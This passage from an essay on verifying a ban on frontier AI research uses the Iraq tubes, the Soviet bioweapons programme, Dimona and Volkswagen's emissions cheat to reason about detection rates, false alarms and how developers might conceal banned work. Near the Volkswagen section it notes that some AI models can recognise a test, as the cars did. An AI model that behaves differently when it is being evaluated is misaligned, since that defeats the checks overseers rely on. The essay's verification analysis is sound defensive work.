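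A famous misreading of dual-use evidence concerned Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations (UN) required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. UN inspectors left in 1998. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, according to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the summary of their National Intelligence Estimate.

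Much of the agencies' evidence concerned equipment. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies believed it wanted them for centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. It had also sought magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. The agencies regarded these attempts, together with Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the tubes, as "compelling evidence". They also cited activity at several suspect nuclear sites and efforts to re-establish a group of weapons personnel. The summary does not cite an order to restart the programme.

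All the agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges based on tubes of this size could enrich enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year, so the tubes could be useful to a nuclear programme. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how likely Iraq was to want the tubes if it had no such programme. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors an 81-millimetre rocket that used tubes of the same dimensions and material. Iraq would have needed tubes like these to make more of the rockets, so the ratio was probably close to 1.

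CIA analysts suspected the rocket explanation was a cover story. Iraq would have given that explanation whether or not it was true, so the statement alone was not evidence either way. The 1996 declaration was much better evidence, because Iraq had made it years before the dispute over the tubes and inspectors could check it against real rockets.

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the majority. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, citing the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested them, and the unusual lack of secrecy in the purchases. It saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing what it would call "an integrated and comprehensive approach" to acquiring nuclear weapons, but it believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire related capabilities.

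Experts at the Energy Department also thought that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. Yet the department's Office of Intelligence judged in its September 2002 technical note *Iraq* that other indicators "collectively" showed an intention to revive the nuclear programme. That argument needed the indicators to be independent, but many of them could have had the same innocent explanation. A country rebuilding its conventional arms industry would also buy machine tools and put its best engineers back to work. The State Department's bureau noted that some of the dual-use goods were, by all indications, for Iraq's missile programme, and that efforts to buy others had begun well before the inspectors left.

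### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American, British and Australian team, searched sites, studied captured documents and interviewed officials. The group reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and that it had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. It also judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, whereas the 2002 estimate had put the stockpile at 100 tonnes or more, much of it added in the previous year. The group investigated suspicious activity at 11 major depots and found plausible alternative explanations, including at the depot analysts had linked most strongly to chemical weapons.

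The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Before the war, analysts had been suspicious because Iraq demanded much greater precision than a simple rocket seemed to need. The investigators traced most of the critical dimensions to a 17-member committee that had tried in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate. An engineer had reportedly made one specification twice as strict as necessary so that the finished parts would pass military inspection. Iraq also wanted a protective coating and careful packing because an earlier batch had corroded outdoors, which had angered the head of the military industries.

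Excessive precision was therefore more likely in a genuine rocket programme than the analysts had assumed. They had expected a rational buyer, but Iraq's engineers were frightened and the programme had already had problems with rust. Some details still didn't fit this explanation. For example, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories shortly before the war. The investigators did not think this was enough to show a nuclear purpose.

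Some of the signs involving personnel were real but ambiguous. From about 1992, Iraq moved former weapons scientists to other state bodies. The investigators considered this consistent both with preserving knowledge for a future programme and with using experts where the country needed them most. In the late 1990s the government raised scientists' pay and prevented those from the old nuclear programme from leaving. The Iraq Survey Group learned that Saddam met regularly with the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission from at least 1999 and sometimes intervened in its personnel matters. An outsider could easily have concluded from all this that a team was forming, but one former scientist said that many colleagues were leaving the commission in 1999 because conditions were so poor.

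In Iraq, similar research disguised a weapons plant at one site and was apparently innocent at another. Iraq had used research on a bacterial pesticide as cover for its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam. A different centre did similar work until 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that it was meant to preserve weapons skills. The group also found no information that Iraq intended its planned magnet factory to support centrifuges, although the work would have preserved useful skills.

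From 1991 to 2003, Iraq's intelligence service ran a very suspicious-looking network of undeclared, secret laboratories that tested chemicals and poisons, including on human subjects. The investigators believed the laboratories mainly served intelligence operations. They found no evidence that the laboratories were producing chemical or biological weapons, though some sources reported plans to make mustard gas and sarin. An unregistered AI team could likewise be hiding illegal activity unrelated to the research ban.

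The investigators also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once UN sanctions ended. But the government had "no formal written strategy or plan" for doing so, and no identifiable group of policymakers or planners separate from Saddam. His lieutenants understood what he wanted from long association and from occasional firm remarks. In 2002, analysts had inferred an active nuclear programme from purchases and staff movements, but two years later the investigators found that the infrastructure was missing.

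The judgment about intent is less certain than the findings about the tubes. It relies heavily on interviews with detainees who feared prosecution, many of whom blamed people who were dead or had fled. Several senior Iraqis told the investigators only that they had assumed Saddam would restart the nuclear programme. But if the judgment is right, a search for written approvals in Iraq would have found nothing because none existed. The head of an AI company could also hope to resume banned research when a treaty lapsed, and senior staff could know this without anyone writing it down. Auditors could then correctly report that they had found no team, tools or approvals, even though the company's head hoped to resume the research.

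Inspectors had an easier task with missiles, because the UN allowed Iraq to have them up to a range of 150 kilometres. In February 2003 the UN convened experts to examine two models, then banned one, the Al Samud II, and ordered Iraq to destroy it, which Iraq had begun to do by early March. But the limit also let Iraq keep its missile engineers employed and its factories largely intact. The government authorised designs for longer-range missiles, which the Iraq Survey Group said would have been clear violations if developed. A limit on the size of AI training runs would have the same weakness, because a developer could keep a complete organisation at work just below it.

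### False alarms and inspections

In Iraq, the mistaken reading helped governments justify a war. False alarms about AI developers would usually do much less harm, but there could be many of them. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials might damage permitted research by applying the rules badly. If inspectors monitored the devices of everyone in the 66 suspicious companies, most of the people they watched would work for the 57 that had done nothing wrong.

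False alarms could also discourage work that a treaty ought to encourage. A company might close its dangerous-capability testing team because it kept attracting inspectors. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. After several mistaken accusations, a state would probably let inspectors see less.

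The usual reply is that an indicator should lead to an inspection, and that only the inspection should determine whether there was a violation. Scher takes this view of several weak signals, such as an unexpected improvement in a model's abilities.

A second check can make accusations much more reliable. Suppose inspectors visited the 66 companies with secret teams and exposed 80% of the violators but wrongly implicated 2% of the compliant companies. They would identify about seven violators and one innocent company, so about 86% of their accusations would be correct. This assumes the inspectors judge each company independently of the first check. If they arrived convinced that every secret team was illegal and treated each explanation as a cover story, the second check would add very little.

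Inspecting all 66 companies would also take more than three years if they were in one country, because MIRI's draft limit is 20 inspections a year on a party's territory. Inspectors could shorten the list by first asking each company for an explanation and checking its records. An honest company with a secret product could show the inspectors its plans in confidence, which might make a visit unnecessary.

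Governments would also have to wait for the results. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

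## Programmes that outsiders missed, and what finding nothing shows

In 2002 analysts believed that Iraq still had a nuclear programme, eleven years after it had ended. Outsiders have also made the opposite mistake and overlooked programmes with thousands of staff. Suppose auditors spend a month at the 2,000-person company and find nobody working on scattered-site training. How much that should reassure them depends on how often such searches fail. The failures at a Soviet weapons programme, an Israeli nuclear site and a German carmaker give some idea of why they do.

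### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. By then the Soviet leadership had already approved a huge expansion of its programme.

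The Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin mass production if war approached. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, puts the number of people involved at 65,000. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 25,000 to 32,000, including 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens.

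In his slides for CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg says the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years. Outsiders had suspicions during that time. After anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. The Americans had no right to inspect, so they could not settle the matter. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme turned out to be ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

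Biopreparat hid its purpose from most of its own staff with layered cover stories, which insiders called legends. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of the work really was civilian. The "closed legend", for people who could see that this was not the whole story, was that the institute developed defences against biological attack. Only staff with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. If the same proportion held across a programme of 65,000 people, about 460 would have known officially. A group of that size would have only a 3% chance of exposure in 18 years under Grimes's leak model, compared with 98% for all 65,000.

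However, people without clearance could guess what the work was for. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only a very inexperienced colleague could have failed to understand it. But according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik recruited 400 scientists for what he thought was a centre for basic research, and learned its real purpose only once it was running.

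The KGB had two departments in every institute, which controlled security, records and communications. It also gave staff a reason to keep working by claiming that the United States had a programme too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings that made this claim. Biopreparat scientists told the two interviewers that nobody had mentioned the treaty to them. *Pravda* announced that the treaty had come into force but did not print the article containing the ban.

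Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. Politburo documents show that he knew about the programme while denying it. When foreign visitors first entered some of the sites in 1991, their hosts lied about what they were seeing.

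President Yeltsin admitted in 1992, the year of a second major defection, that the programme existed. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard, the record of the British parliament. The talks on further access ended in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to the US Congress in 2014.

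Zilinskas adds that almost everything outsiders know comes from people who worked in the civilian part. The officers who ran the programme have either said nothing or denied that it was offensive. Historians therefore know least about the people who were most successful at keeping it secret, and even the 65,000 figure could be wrong in ways that nobody outside can check.

### Dimona

Israel signed a secret nuclear agreement with France in 1957, but American officials did not identify the resulting complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert, until late 1960. According to a US government postmortem excerpted by the Institute for Palestine Studies, the delay was due to poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence.

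President Kennedy then demanded regular access. In 1963 he warned Israel's leaders that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the reactor, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He wanted two visits a year but never got them. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) counts nine visits by American teams between 1961 and 1969. None of the teams learned that the site had a large underground plant for extracting plutonium.

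Israel limited what the visitors could see by keeping their visits short. In January 1964 three scientists spent about 11 hours at Dimona and left believing that they had inspected every significant facility. For the 1965 visit the United States asked for two days and got one. A memorandum to the White House, *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that ten hours were too few for as detailed a visit as the team would have liked, but that the team thought them sufficient. The team found no weapons-related activity, but it did find a disorganised institution with low morale among senior staff, which may have made the site seem less threatening.

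Israel had decided to build a weapon before the first inspector arrived. The French company Saint-Gobain was building the plant under a separate contract and finished it in about 1965. The inspectors' reasoning would have been sensible if the site had no such plant, because Israel would then have needed two or three years to build a weapon after deciding to, and US intelligence agencies were reasonably confident of noticing that decision. Verifiers of an AI ban could also miss an earlier decision if they searched only for approvals signed after the ban began.

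The secret became public in October 1986, about 20 years after the plant started work, when the London *Sunday Times* published an account and photographs from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. He said that about 2,700 people worked there in his time, of whom about 150 could enter the underground plant. The numbers in the 1960s may have been different. Israeli agents abducted him before the article appeared, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

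Some Americans had understood much earlier. Robert Webber, the science attaché at the embassy in Tel Aviv, was convinced in the 1960s that Israel wanted nuclear weapons, and hinted that it was deceiving the inspectors. i24NEWS's *Evidence shows US knew about Israeli nuclear program in 1960s* describes declassified papers, including an intelligence report from December 1960, which suggest that the White House knew more than the inspectors did. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* covers the same release but concludes that Israel deceived the American government. Both accounts may be right about different officials. Haaretz reports that in the mid-1960s the American government had many suspicions but no definitive evidence. The inspectors' clean reports may have made those suspicions easier to set aside, although a ten-hour tour could not have ruled out a hidden plant.

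The US government also stood to benefit from a clean report. President Johnson hoped to prevent an arms race by assuring President Nasser of Egypt that Dimona was peaceful. In *Israel crosses the threshold*, Cohen (2006) cites Israel's unique support within the United States as a reason American leaders found it hard to confront the country. This does not prove that the inspectors deliberately overlooked evidence. Johnson's officials refused when Prime Minister Eshkol tried to postpone the 1965 visit by a year, but they accepted his one-day limit.

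### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's regulators had better access than the Dimona inspectors because they could test the product itself. From 2006 the company's engineers designed a diesel engine for the American market, but found that they could not meet the new emissions limits with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

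The scheme needed no secret building and few people. In January 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had charged six executives and employees and that an engineer, James Liang, had already pleaded guilty. More people probably knew, since somebody had to install the software and later update it, but they were a tiny part of a company with about 600,000 employees. They worked in ordinary engine development departments on a product the company was advertising.

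The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned the tests that exposed the software because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It expected the American versions to prove this and was not looking for fraud. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team it hired at West Virginia University, the researchers tested three cars on the road and in the laboratory between March and May 2013, and submitted their report in May 2014. The software had evaded detection for years because regulators always ran the same published test.

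A faulty part could have caused the high emissions, so they were not yet evidence of a conspiracy. Volkswagen employees encouraged that explanation for over 18 months, giving regulators misleading data as the regulators asked more specific questions. Engineers admitted the scheme to California's regulator on 3 September 2015, after officials had threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. It had begun about nine years earlier.

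The criminal investigation that followed revealed the organisation behind the software. Prosecutors allege, for instance, that a head of engine development held a meeting about disagreements over the project and let it proceed, knowing that the cars could pass only by cheating. Employees were deleting files even after the admission. A court convicted the company of three felonies, including obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

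An outside test could expose an AI developer in a similar way if the public could use a model with the prohibited capability. However, some models can recognise a test, as the cars could. Research on training across scattered sites would be harder to detect because there might be no product for outsiders to test.

### Whether the same secrecy would work at an AI developer

All three organisations had a legitimate cover, and an AI developer would have one at least as good. Biopreparat had to present weapons institutes as civilian ones, although only about 15% of their work was civilian. At the 2,000-person company, a covert team of 12 would have nearly 2,000 colleagues doing real, permitted work with the same tools.

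Dividing knowledge would be harder. AI researchers often share code and read each other's results, so a manager who isolates a project loses useful criticism and makes people curious. Unlike a Soviet weapons scientist, an AI engineer can also resign and join a rival, which would benefit if the old firm got into trouble. If each member of the team of 12 had a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one left would be 86%. For a team of 40 it would be nearly certain. The 15% is invented, and managers would choose people likely to stay, but even at 5% the chance for the smaller team would be 46%.

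People who leave may stay silent because they signed a confidentiality agreement or broke the law while working there. A government running its own project could also forbid its researchers to resign or travel. Staff moving between firms therefore makes secrecy harder mainly for private developers, and mainly where former employees can report safely.

Automated research, by contrast, would make a project harder to detect. Vector needed more than 4,000 people without the highest clearance, so it had to keep up cover stories for them. A project that gave routine work to AI agents could do without most such people. Agents also don't resign or defect, although they do leave logs. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warn that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff that a country needs to design a bomb and conceal the work.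 Automation could remove a larger share of what outsiders might notice in an AI project, because research on AI methods may need few chips, whereas a bomb-maker would still need nuclear material.

Developers can control what visitors see more easily than Israel could. Changing the permissions on a code repository takes seconds and involves no visible construction. METR's embedded evaluators have far more time at Anthropic than the American scientists had at Dimona, which makes a staged tour harder to keep up, but the company still decides which systems are off limits. Former employees could tell auditors which teams and rooms the tour left out.

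Insiders' fear of punishment would depend on whether the violator is a state or a company. A state can imprison people who talk, as Israel imprisoned Vanunu. A company can dismiss and sue them, which may be enough to keep them quiet, since no Volkswagen employee seems to have told American regulators about the software before the road tests. An AI engineer whom several competitors want to hire has less to fear from dismissal, unless those competitors also avoid whistleblowers.

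Some verifiers would prefer not to find a violation, and neither staff movement nor automation does much to solve that problem. A government may depend on a developer for tax revenue or military systems. A treaty's supporters may fear that an accusation would destroy the treaty, much as British and American leaders worried about weakening Gorbachev. Private evaluators may want to be invited back. Several verifiers with different interests would help. The West Virginia researchers, for example, had no part in approving Volkswagen's cars, so they had no earlier decision to defend.

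### What a clean result is worth

A clean search changes the odds of a violation by a likelihood ratio, just as a suspicious finding does. Let *p* be the probability of a violation beforehand, *d* the detection probability and *f* the chance that the search wrongly flags an honest developer. After a clean result, the probability of a violation is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

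Suppose 10 of 200 developers (5%) are cheating. A search that finds 60% of violations catches six of them and misses four. If it also wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, about 180 of the 190 honest ones pass. A developer that passes therefore has about a 2% chance of being a cheater.

If 40 of the 200 developers were cheating and the search found only 20% of violations, it would miss 32 of them. The probability that a developer that passed was cheating would be about 17%, only slightly below the 20% before the search. The table gives the results for other searches, again with a 5% false-alarm rate.

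| Probability before the search | Share of violations the search finds | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 95% | 1.3% |

Passing even a good search is less reassuring when there was strong reason for suspicion beforehand. If a developer initially has a 20% chance of cheating and passes a search that finds 60% of violations, it is still about twice as likely to be cheating as an unsearched developer with a 5% chance.

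A clean result also provides no evidence about places the inspectors didn't search. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of cheating inside its declared laboratories and a 10% chance of cheating somewhere else. Inspectors who would find 60% of violations in the declared laboratories search them and find nothing. The overall probability of cheating falls from 20% to about 15%, and undeclared sites account for about 70% of what remains. At Dimona, visitors learned about the buildings above ground from their tours, but drew a conclusion about the whole complex.

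Verifiers can also give a clean result too little weight. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Leitenberg finds it clear that Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons programme between 1971 and 1992, yet the KGB kept telling Soviet scientists that one existed. Some officials may have believed it, as American agencies had encouraged the belief until mid-1971 by sending false reports of a continuing programme through a double agent. A verifier who treats every empty laboratory as proof that the real one is elsewhere is assuming a detection probability of zero, so no inspection can clear anybody.

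### Why the detection probability is usually unknown

A search's success rate is the number of violations it found divided by the number that existed. Nobody knows the second number, because it includes violations that are still secret. Analysts have to use known cases, which are disproportionately the ones that somebody was able to find.

The resulting error can be large. In a hypothetical set of 20 secret programmes, inspectors find six, defectors later expose four more, and ten stay hidden forever. A historian would know of ten programmes, credit the inspectors with six and report a detection probability of 60%, when the true figure is 30%. If a developer had a 20% prior probability of violation, the historian would calculate that a clean inspection lowered it to under 10%, when it should still be about 16%.

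Programmes that came to light for reasons unrelated to the search make a fairer sample. Allison and Herzog note that international safeguards had largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme before its discovery in 1991, after Iraq had lost a war. South Africa disclosed its bombs voluntarily, and Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. For each case, an analyst could check what inspectors had already worked out. There are too few cases for a reliable percentage, and they are not typical either, since governments that lose wars or change course may differ from others.

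The formal models don't solve this problem. Allison and Herzog compare the ability of states to hide nuclear programmes with the ability of agencies to find them. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20 on an abstract scale, to reflect what they see as the current consensus that detection has the advantage. They say the model is not meant to predict anything. It is useful for showing what happens if concealment improves steadily with commercial AI while detection improves only in jumps after a crisis, but it can't be used to estimate what share of violations an inspection would find.

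No ban on frontier AI research has been in force, so AI lacks even a biased sample. Any percentage for an AI inspection, including the 60% and 20% used here, is an assumption until somebody tests it.

### Planted violations and repeated searches

Verifiers could measure their detection rate by planting violations themselves. Airport security agencies do this with undercover testers. In 2015, according to press reports, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a detection rate of about 4%, which a passenger survey or a count of confiscated items would not have revealed.

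The chief executive and one security officer at an AI company might agree to host a test. A dozen engineers would do harmless work under a false project name, with a locked repository and a reserved cluster. Auditors would know that tests took place but not where or when. If they found six of ten such teams, the best estimate of their detection probability would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Narrowing that range to between 50% and 70% would take about 100 tests, so verifiers would have to pool results from many companies.

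Even then, the estimate would probably be too high. Members of a test team do not fear prison, and the people who design the test may think of the same hiding places as the auditors. A company could also tip off the auditors to make its oversight look strong, or learn from the test how to hide a real project. If employees came to assume that every odd project was a drill, they might ignore a real one, so the verifier should reward people who report a planted team in good faith.

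Rival states are unlikely to let each other plant a test team in a military laboratory. Each government could stage tests on its own territory, but a cheating government would want its test teams to be easy to find, so that a later inspection that found nothing would seem more convincing.

Two independent searches can give an estimate without any planting. Biologists use this method to count animals. Suppose an intelligence service identifies eight violators and an inspectorate, working separately, confirms six, with three names on both lists. The intelligence service found three of the inspectorate's six, so its detection probability is about 50%. Its eight violators are therefore about half of the total, which would be about 16. Eleven are known, so about five have been missed. The estimated total is too low if both organisations tend to catch the same careless violators, and it is worthless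 if they share their leads.

Repeated searches can also raise the chance of detection. Five independent searches that each find 20% of violations would together find 67%. If a developer had a 20% prior probability of being in violation, five clean results would lower it to about 10%. But repeated searches also produce more false alarms. If each search had a 5% false alarm rate, 23% of honest developers would trigger at least one alarm in five searches, and somebody would have to investigate every alarm.

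The searches must actually be independent. If each of nine visits to Dimona had an independent 20% chance of finding the plant, together they would have an 87% chance. But all nine teams saw what their hosts chose to show them. Suppose instead there was a 50% chance that no guided tour could find the plant, and that otherwise each tour had a 40% chance of finding it. The first visit would still have a 20% chance, but nine visits together would have only about a 50% chance, and a tenth would add almost nothing.

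Auditors at the 2,000-person company would therefore do better to change their method than to repeat the same visit. They could compare payroll with project lists one year, trace unexplained chip time the next, and talk to former employees the year after. They should not announce the order, since Volkswagen's engineers could write their software only because they knew how regulators would test the cars.
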